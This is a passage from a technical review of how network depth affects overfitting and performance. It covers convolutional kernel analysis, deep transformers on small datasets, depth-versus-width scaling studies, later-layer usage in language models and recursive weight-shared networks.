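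To rule out training problems, they studied infinitely wide networks. Training such a network gives the same predictions as kernel regression, which predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between images and has an exact solution, so there is no search that could fail. Using 250 pictures of planes and 250 of trucks, they found that test error again fell and then rose as depth increased.

They then worked out why in a simpler case, with no nonlinear steps. The similarity between images x and x′ is a sum over all pairs of pixels,

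K(x, x′) = Σ Θ_ij · x_i · x′_j

where Θ_ij is the weight given to pixel i of one image together with pixel j of the other. Each added layer replaces every weight with the sum of itself and its two neighbours along the diagonal, up to a constant:

Θ_ij → Θ_(i−1)(j−1) + Θ_ij + Θ_(i+1)(j+1)

Weights that would fall outside the image count as zero. In a network that averages its final layer, all the weights are equal at depth zero, so the kernel compares only the average brightness of two images. Adding layers shrinks the weights linking distant pixels relative to those linking nearby pixels, because their diagonals are shorter and more of their neighbours fall outside the image.

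A row of four pixels shows the effect (the author's own calculation from their formula). As depth grows, the factor by which each layer multiplies the weights approaches 2.62 for those linking a pixel to itself, 2.41 for those linking adjacent pixels and 1 for those linking the two ends. After 20 layers, the adjacent weights are about a fifth of the same-pixel ones. At infinite depth, only the same-pixel weights matter, so the kernel compares images one pixel at a time and ignores shapes. The kernel works best at an intermediate depth, where it combines neighbouring pixels over about the right distance.

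In a test on handwritten zeros and ones, the loss was lowest at roughly the depth where the weights best matched the pattern that separates the digits. This mechanism differs from ordinary memorization because the very deep network fits its training images using a poor measure of which images are alike. The mechanism is also specific to convolution, and if the image wraps around at its edges, the simplified kernel doesn't change with depth. The calculation gives no reason to expect a best depth in transformers.

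### Whether the rise survives regularization

Nichani and colleagues didn't test this. They list augmentation but no weight decay or dropout in the settings for their residual networks, and they deliberately omit the penalty on large coefficients from their kernel regression.

On this theory, error should still rise somewhat with depth even with the best penalty. A tuned penalty would reduce the error that comes from fitting noise, but it would not restore the links between neighbouring pixels that a very deep kernel has lost. The earlier theorem, in which a tuned penalty removes double descent, does not cover this case. It applies to models that gain input features as they grow, whereas added depth here changes the weight on features the model already has.

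Results from trained networks are more favourable to depth. With stochastic depth, a 1,202-layer network beat a 110-layer one. With clear shortcuts, 1,001 layers beat 164 using a weight decay of only 0.0001. The two deeper networks go far beyond the 100 layers at which Nichani and colleagues stopped, though they were trained on twice as many images and had different architectures. Better training and regularization probably move the best depth much higher, and may or may not remove the point at which more depth hurts. A direct test would retune weight decay at every depth, as Kim and colleagues did for every size of language model, but none of these depth studies did so.

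### Deep transformers on a few thousand examples

The evidence for transformers comes from a task with even less data. In *Optimizing Deeper Transformers on Small Datasets* (2020), Xu, Kumar and colleagues used Spider, a set of 10,181 questions to be translated into SQL, a database query language. They added new transformer layers on top of RoBERTa, a pretrained 24-layer language model, and trained the whole stack.

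Standard training for transformers relies on large batches, a gradual warmup and layer normalization, which rescales the values inside each layer. Large batches tend to give worse results on unseen data when the dataset is only a few times larger than the batch. The researchers therefore removed the warmup, and the normalization in the new layers, and made the starting weights much smaller. For the type of layer used on Spider, they multiply the weights by

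1/√(N(4μ² + 2μ + 2))

N is the number of new layers, and μ is the largest input they receive from RoBERTa, typically around 10. With 24 layers the factor is about 0.01. The square root keeps the total effect of one training step on the output about the same regardless of depth. Since each block also has a residual connection, the tiny weights make every new layer start out almost copying its input, which is the starting point needed for He and colleagues' argument about added layers.

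| New layers | Starting weights | Epochs | Accuracy on Spider's development set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Standard | 60 | 66.9% |
| 8 | Standard | 100 | 69.2% |
| 8 | Scaled down | 60 | 73.5% |
| 24 | Scaled down | 60 | 75.0% |
| 24 | An earlier scaling method | 60 | Training failed |

The researchers conclude that deep transformers seem to fail on small datasets because of how they are trained, not their architecture. Most of the gain in the table came from better initialization, which added 6.6 points with no extra layers. Tripling the number of new layers added 1.5 points, or about 15 questions on a development set of roughly 1,000. The extra layers helped mainly on the harder questions. For ReClor, a set of 6,139 logic questions from exams such as the GMAT, the researchers added only four layers to RoBERTa.

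The experiment shows that 24 new layers can avoid overfitting on about 10,000 examples when they sit on top of 24 pretrained layers. The pretrained layers had already learned from a large body of text, so they gave the new layers useful inputs from the first step. The same data might not be enough to train all 48 layers from random weights.

### Studies published in 2026

*A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) trained residual networks at several depths and widths. Test loss usually fell as either increased. On CIFAR-10, however, it could rise again with depth in narrow networks, while wider networks improved much more steadily with depth. On CIFAR-100, it did not rise again within the depths tested.

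This is nearly the reverse of what Nichani and colleagues saw, since only their narrowest networks showed no rise. The two results may have different causes. In their 2020 study, the rise occurred in networks wide enough to fit all the training data, while a narrow, deep network may be hard to train. Test loss alone can't distinguish these causes, so the training loss needs checking at every depth.

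*On Compatible Generalization Bounds of Deep Residual Networks* (2026) measured the gap between test and training loss as layers were added. It treats a residual network as a continuous process carried out in steps, and its results suggest that these networks approach a limit as depth increases. If so, overfitting need not keep growing with depth in networks built this way.

The gains from extra depth can also be too small to justify the added computation. *The Effective Depth Paradox* (2026) reports that going from 16 to 19 layers in a plain network on CIFAR-10 added 0.3 points of accuracy for 29% more computation, and that depth was more worthwhile in architectures with shortcuts, which give the signal shorter paths through the network.

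## Whether depth matters apart from width and parameter count

Adding a layer to a transformer adds parameters (about 12 times the square of its width), more arithmetic per token, and another sequential step that can build on the results of earlier layers. Any of these could explain why a deeper network does better or worse, so researchers try to change one while holding another fixed.

| Change to the network | Parameters | Arithmetic per token | Steps in sequence |
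|---|---|---|---|
| Add layers | More | More | More |
| Widen the layers | More | More | Same |
| Add layers but make them all narrower | Same | About the same | More |
| Apply the same layers again | Same | More | More |

### Trading depth for width at equal size

Kaplan and colleagues fixed the number of parameters outside the embeddings and varied depth and width. A network with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 had a loss within 3% of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. Across networks ranging from 2 layers and a width of 128 to 207 layers and a width of 768, loss depended almost entirely on the number of these parameters. Only networks with fewer than two layers, or with extreme shapes, clearly departed from the trend.

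Lowering loss by 3% takes nearly 50% more parameters (author's calculation), because "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" finds that loss is proportional to the parameter count raised to the power −0.076. A network with a badly chosen shape could therefore waste up to a third of its parameters and still have a loss within 3% of the best. The paper's networks also trained on 22 billion tokens with almost no overfitting, so the result is weak evidence for which shape is best when text is scarce.

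Networks with the same number of layer parameters also differ in total size and compute, and the differences are largest in small networks. A network with 12 layers and width 256 has 9.4 million layer parameters, as does one with 3 layers and width 512. With a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, a single embedding table adds 8.4 million parameters to the narrow network and 16.8 million to the wide one.

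But the narrow network does more arithmetic. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token leaves out the work of comparing each token with the others in its context. By Kaplan and colleagues' count, this work increases the estimate by a fraction equal to the context length divided by 12 times the width. With a context of 1,024 tokens, the increase is 5% at a width of 1,600, 17% at 512 and 33% at 256.

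### How width limits useful depth

In *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention* (2020), Levine, Wies and colleagues disputed the conclusion that shape hardly matters. They pointed out that in Kaplan and colleagues' own plots, depth clearly helps in networks of up to six layers. They argued that depth is so effective that a network soon reaches the limit of what its width can represent.

The analysis uses a simplified transformer without nonlinear steps or normalization. Each layer multiplies together three copies of its input, so after L layers an output can combine (3^L − 1)/2 input vectors, which is 4 for two layers, 364 for six and 265,720 for twelve.

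Separation rank measures how complicated an interaction a network can model between two groups of its input tokens. The network's output is written as a sum of terms, each a function of one group multiplied by a function of the other, and the separation rank is the smallest number of terms needed. A network with rank 1 models no interaction between the groups, and a higher rank allows more complicated interactions.

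Up to a certain depth, the separation rank grows double-exponentially with the number of layers but only polynomially with width, so a shallower network would need an enormous width to match a deeper one. Past that depth, extra layers and extra width help about equally. This threshold grows with the logarithm of the width, so doubling the width raises it by a fixed number of layers.

The theory covers what a network can represent, not what training finds or how well the network predicts new text, so Levine and colleagues also trained networks of 6 to 48 layers. They saw both patterns, and a further one in which a network too deep for its size did worse than a shallower, wider network with as many parameters. They fitted a curve to the sizes at which the best depth changed and used it to project the best depths and widths for OpenAI's 2020 GPT-3 language models.

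| GPT-3 model | Layers and width as trained | Projected best layers and width |
|---|---|---|
| 125M | 12 and 768 | 23 and 555 |
| 1.3B | 24 and 2,048 | 42 and 1,550 |
| 13B | 40 and 5,140 | 60 and 4,200 |
| 175B | 96 and 12,288 | 80 and 13,500 |

By these projections, most of the models were too shallow and the largest was too deep. Each doubling of width raises the best depth by about 12 or 13 layers (the author's own calculation). Extending that trend downward gives 9 layers at a width of 256 and zero at a width of about 150, so the fit fails for very small networks. It still suggests that extra layers help a narrow network less than a wide one.

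### The Gemstones models

McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025) varied shape more systematically in *Gemstones*. They trained 22 transformers with 50 million to 2 billion parameters, 3 to 80 layers and widths of 256 to 3,072, each on 350 billion tokens of web text. They tested several shapes at each of five sizes and adjusted the learning rate and starting weights for each shape, which reduces the risk that one shape does best only because the settings suit it.

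For the same number of operations, the deeper networks had lower loss. Among the networks of about a billion parameters, accuracy on a set of multiple-choice tests rose as depth increased from 8 to 18 to 36 layers. The same pattern held at 500 million and 2 billion parameters. The networks ranked in the same order on all four web datasets used for validation.

The wider networks usually performed better for the same number of GPU hours. McLeish and colleagues attribute this to their training software, which runs wide layers efficiently by splitting each layer across many chips. They recommend that others time a few training steps of each shape on their own hardware. This takes minutes for a small network, and the result on a single chip may well differ from theirs.

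The two studies agree fairly well that depth helps at equal size, that the gain is modest, and that a network can be too deep. But neither study covers networks trained on only one unique token per parameter, as a 10-million-parameter network would be on a 10-million-token dataset. The largest Gemstones network processed 175 tokens per parameter, and the smallest about 7,000. McLeish and colleagues also describe the literature on shape as inconclusive, and mention a study by Petty and colleagues that found diminishing benefits from depth in transformers with fewer than 400 million parameters.

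### Whether language models use their later layers

If depth helps because later layers build on earlier ones, a deep network should use its last layers to do something the earlier layers can't. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) reports little sign of this in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen model families. In these models, residual connections add each layer's output to a running total called the residual stream.

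In one experiment, researchers skipped one layer at a time in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as it processed maths problems. Skipping a layer in the first half changed what many later layers computed. Skipping one in the second half changed the prediction for the next token but barely affected the other layers or the predictions for tokens further on. The later layers therefore seem mostly to refine the probabilities for the next token.

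The models didn't use more layers for harder maths problems either, or for questions that take more steps to answer, though the researchers used only 20 examples for each level. They also trained linear maps from the layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to those of a 14-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative position matched best, as if the larger model had stretched the same computation over more layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) also reports that the share of layers a model effectively uses stays about constant as models grow.

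Deeper models still perform better. Among 132 models on a public leaderboard, Csordás and colleagues found that depth predicted scores even after they controlled for other measures of size. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) suggests how both findings can be true. It reports that loss falls in inverse proportion to depth, probably because many similar layers average out one another's errors, as in an ensemble. If so, extra depth mostly adds averaging, which width or a second network might also provide.

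### Normalization and the later layers

*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song et al., 2025) attributes the weakness of later layers to where the network applies normalization. Most current language models use Pre-LN, which rescales the input to each layer's computation and then adds the result to the residual stream. At the start of training, the outputs are about the same size in every layer, but the stream grows with each layer. If each layer added an unrelated vector of length 1, the stream would have length 10 after 100 layers, and the next layer would change it by only about a tenth.

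Removing a single layer from trained models gave results that fit this explanation. In DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models, which use Pre-LN, removing one of the deeper layers without retraining often barely changed scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. In BERT-Large, an older model that normalizes after the addition, the deep layers mattered most. The researchers then trained two 130-million-parameter networks that differed only in where they normalized, and saw the same contrast.

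Such tests don't show that a network trained without those layers would do as well. They may also make the layers look less useful than they are, because refining probabilities can lower the loss without changing which answer the model ranks first.

Sun and colleagues' remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the normalized input of layer ℓ by 1/√ℓ. In a 12-layer network it cut the variance of the final layer's output from as much as 175 to about 25. It also lowered perplexity at every size they compared.

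| Parameters | Training tokens | Perplexity, Pre-LN | Perplexity, with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130M | 2.2B | 26.73 | 25.76 |
| 250M | 3.9B | 21.92 | 20.35 |
| 350M | 6.0B | 19.58 | 18.20 |
| 1B | 8.9B | 17.02 | 15.71 |

At a billion parameters, LayerNorm Scaling improves the loss by 0.08, but the reason is less certain. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) tested it with three measures of how much a network uses its later layers and found no benefit on any of them. Starting with fewer layers and adding more during training did increase the use of depth. LayerNorm Scaling could therefore be improving the loss without increasing the use of later layers.

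LayerNorm Scaling also seems to stop working in very deep networks. *LayerRoPE* (2026) compared several kinds of normalization in networks of up to 512 layers, tuning the learning rate separately for each kind at every depth. LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers. Ordinary Pre-LN stopped improving after 256 layers and was worse at 512. The paper's own method, also called LayerRoPE, had the lowest loss at every depth. Depth that harms one design can therefore help another, as it did when He and colleagues removed the extra operations from the shortcut path of their 1,001-layer image network.

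Small networks are unlikely to approach 256 layers, but later layers can start contributing less at much smaller depths. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) varied only the number of layers, from 12 to 32, and found that the deeper networks used their layers less effectively.

Weight decay may add to the problem when data is scarce. Csordás and colleagues note that a network could compensate for the growing residual stream with larger weights in its later layers, but that weight decay discourages this. The heavy weight decay that suits large networks on little text may therefore weaken their later layers, which would favour width over depth, though none of these studies tested that.

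### Repeating one block

A network can also be made deeper without adding parameters, by applying the same layers several times. Kaplan and colleagues compared such networks with ordinary transformers on plentiful text. The networks that reused layers did slightly better for the same parameter count and slightly worse for the same amount of computation.

That trade is more attractive when data is limited and compute is plentiful. In the BabyLM setting, standard transformers had scored worse once their size or the number of passes over the 10 million words went past a certain point. Gülbahar and colleagues therefore tried using the compute on a recursive network, which applies a single transformer block a fixed number of times before predicting the next token. Only the normalization settings and some small added constants differ between steps.

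With 27.6 million parameters and 10 million words of training data, a recursive network's average score on three tests rose as recursion steps increased from 4 to 16, then fell slightly by 32. At 16 steps, one run scored 46.16 and the average of three runs was 45.80, against 45.07 for the best standard network. The three-run average gives the fairer estimate of the gain, about 0.7 points. Since one run differed from that average by about 0.4 points, some of the small decline after 16 steps could be noise.

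| Training words | Network | Parameters | Average score | Time on A100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10M | Standard, 12 layers | 28.7M | 45.07 | 9 minutes |
| 10M | Recursive, 16 steps | 27.6M | 45.80 | 21 minutes |
| 100M | Standard, 12 layers | 1.22B | 63.47 | 17.6 hours |
| 100M | Recursive, 24 steps | 124M | 61.92 | 22.6 hours |
| 100M | Recursive, 24 steps | 404M | 63.93 | 64.4 hours |

Trained on 100 million words, the 404-million-parameter recursive network slightly outscored a standard one three times its size, but took 3.7 times as long to train. The 124-million-parameter version beat the large standard network on grammar (80.1% against 79.7% on BLiMP) but scored lower on the other two tests. This fits the suggestion that a network needs parameters to store facts, and that extra computation can't replace those parameters.

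The recursive network's gain could come partly from its width, not only from its number of steps. At 10 million words, it is 640 values wide and the standard network is 384, because sharing one block leaves enough parameters for a wider one. Its block also has an unusually large feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The sweep from 4 to 16 steps is cleaner evidence for the effect of steps, because the score rose while the shape and nearly all the parameters stayed the same.

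Gülbahar and colleagues attribute the decline after 16 steps to optimization difficulty. Because the same block runs many times, the effect of a small change to its parameters can grow with every repetition. If the block instead changes its input very little, more steps add almost nothing. If this explanation is right, the decline is a form of degradation, and a higher training loss at 32 steps than at 16 would confirm it. The researchers also did not retune the training settings for each number of steps, so the best number might be higher with better settings.

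In the 404-million-parameter network, about half of the tokens had reached their final top prediction by step 16 of 24, and about four fifths by step 23. Stopping early on tokens that settle early could save computation, though the researchers did not try it.

Csordás and colleagues also found some support for sharing layers. They trained ordinary transformers and MoEUT, a design that reuses its layers, on generated maths problems, with 244 million parameters each. MoEUT used more of its depth than the ordinary transformer, and how much it used depended more on the problem. On multiplication and division problems longer than those in training, MoEUT got 63% right and the ordinary transformer 48% when neither model was trained to predict the question text. When both were, MoEUT got 36% and the ordinary transformer 41%.

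### A two-layer network trained on about 1,000 puzzles

The most extreme use of repetition is on puzzles. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, a single two-layer, 7-million-parameter network that runs repeatedly on the same problem. It learns from about 1,000 examples of tasks such as Sudoku, mazes and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples.

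Its predecessor, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, used two networks that repeat at different rates and had 27 million parameters. The smaller model generalized considerably better, solving 45% of the test puzzles in the first version of ARC-AGI and 8% in the harder second version, more than most large language models at the time.

Seven million parameters for 1,000 examples is 7,000 per example, about ten times the ratio of the best wide image networks on CIFAR-10, so the network isn't too small to memorize its data. The result shows that a network with very few distinct layers can solve problems that take many steps of reasoning by reusing them. The comparison with the older model can't show how much the number of layers contributed, because the design and parameter count also changed.

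Puzzles may also be unusually well suited to applying the same layer repeatedly. A Sudoku has one correct solution, and the same rules apply at every stage of solving it, so a layer that improves a partial answer is worth applying again. Sorting support tickets, by contrast, may take only a few steps, even if the network has more available.

### Sizes and datasets that remain untested

On small datasets, there is better evidence that depth helps by adding computation than by adding capacity. In the 10-million-word sweep, repeating a block raised scores at a size where more parameters or more epochs had lowered them. But the sweep covers only one text collection, one network shape and up to 32 steps, and the gain is under one point. None of these studies repeated the experiment on 1 million words or on a classification task with tens of thousands of labels.

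Kaplan and colleagues, Levine and colleagues, and McLeish and colleagues covered many combinations of depth and width, but none of them retuned weight decay for each combination on a small, repeated dataset. The BabyLM sweep of standard transformers kept depth fixed, and the image studies that compared depth with width used convolutional networks.

A person with 10 million tokens could fill part of this gap with little compute. Networks of 3 layers and width 512, 6 layers and width 362, 12 layers and width 256, and 24 layers and width 181 all have about 9.4 million parameters in their layers. If their compressed embedding tables were also equal in size, the networks would differ almost only in shape. Each would need its own search over learning rate and weight decay, and a record of both its training loss and its loss on unseen text. Applying the layers of the 6-layer network two or four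 times would then test the effect of extra computation at the same parameter count.
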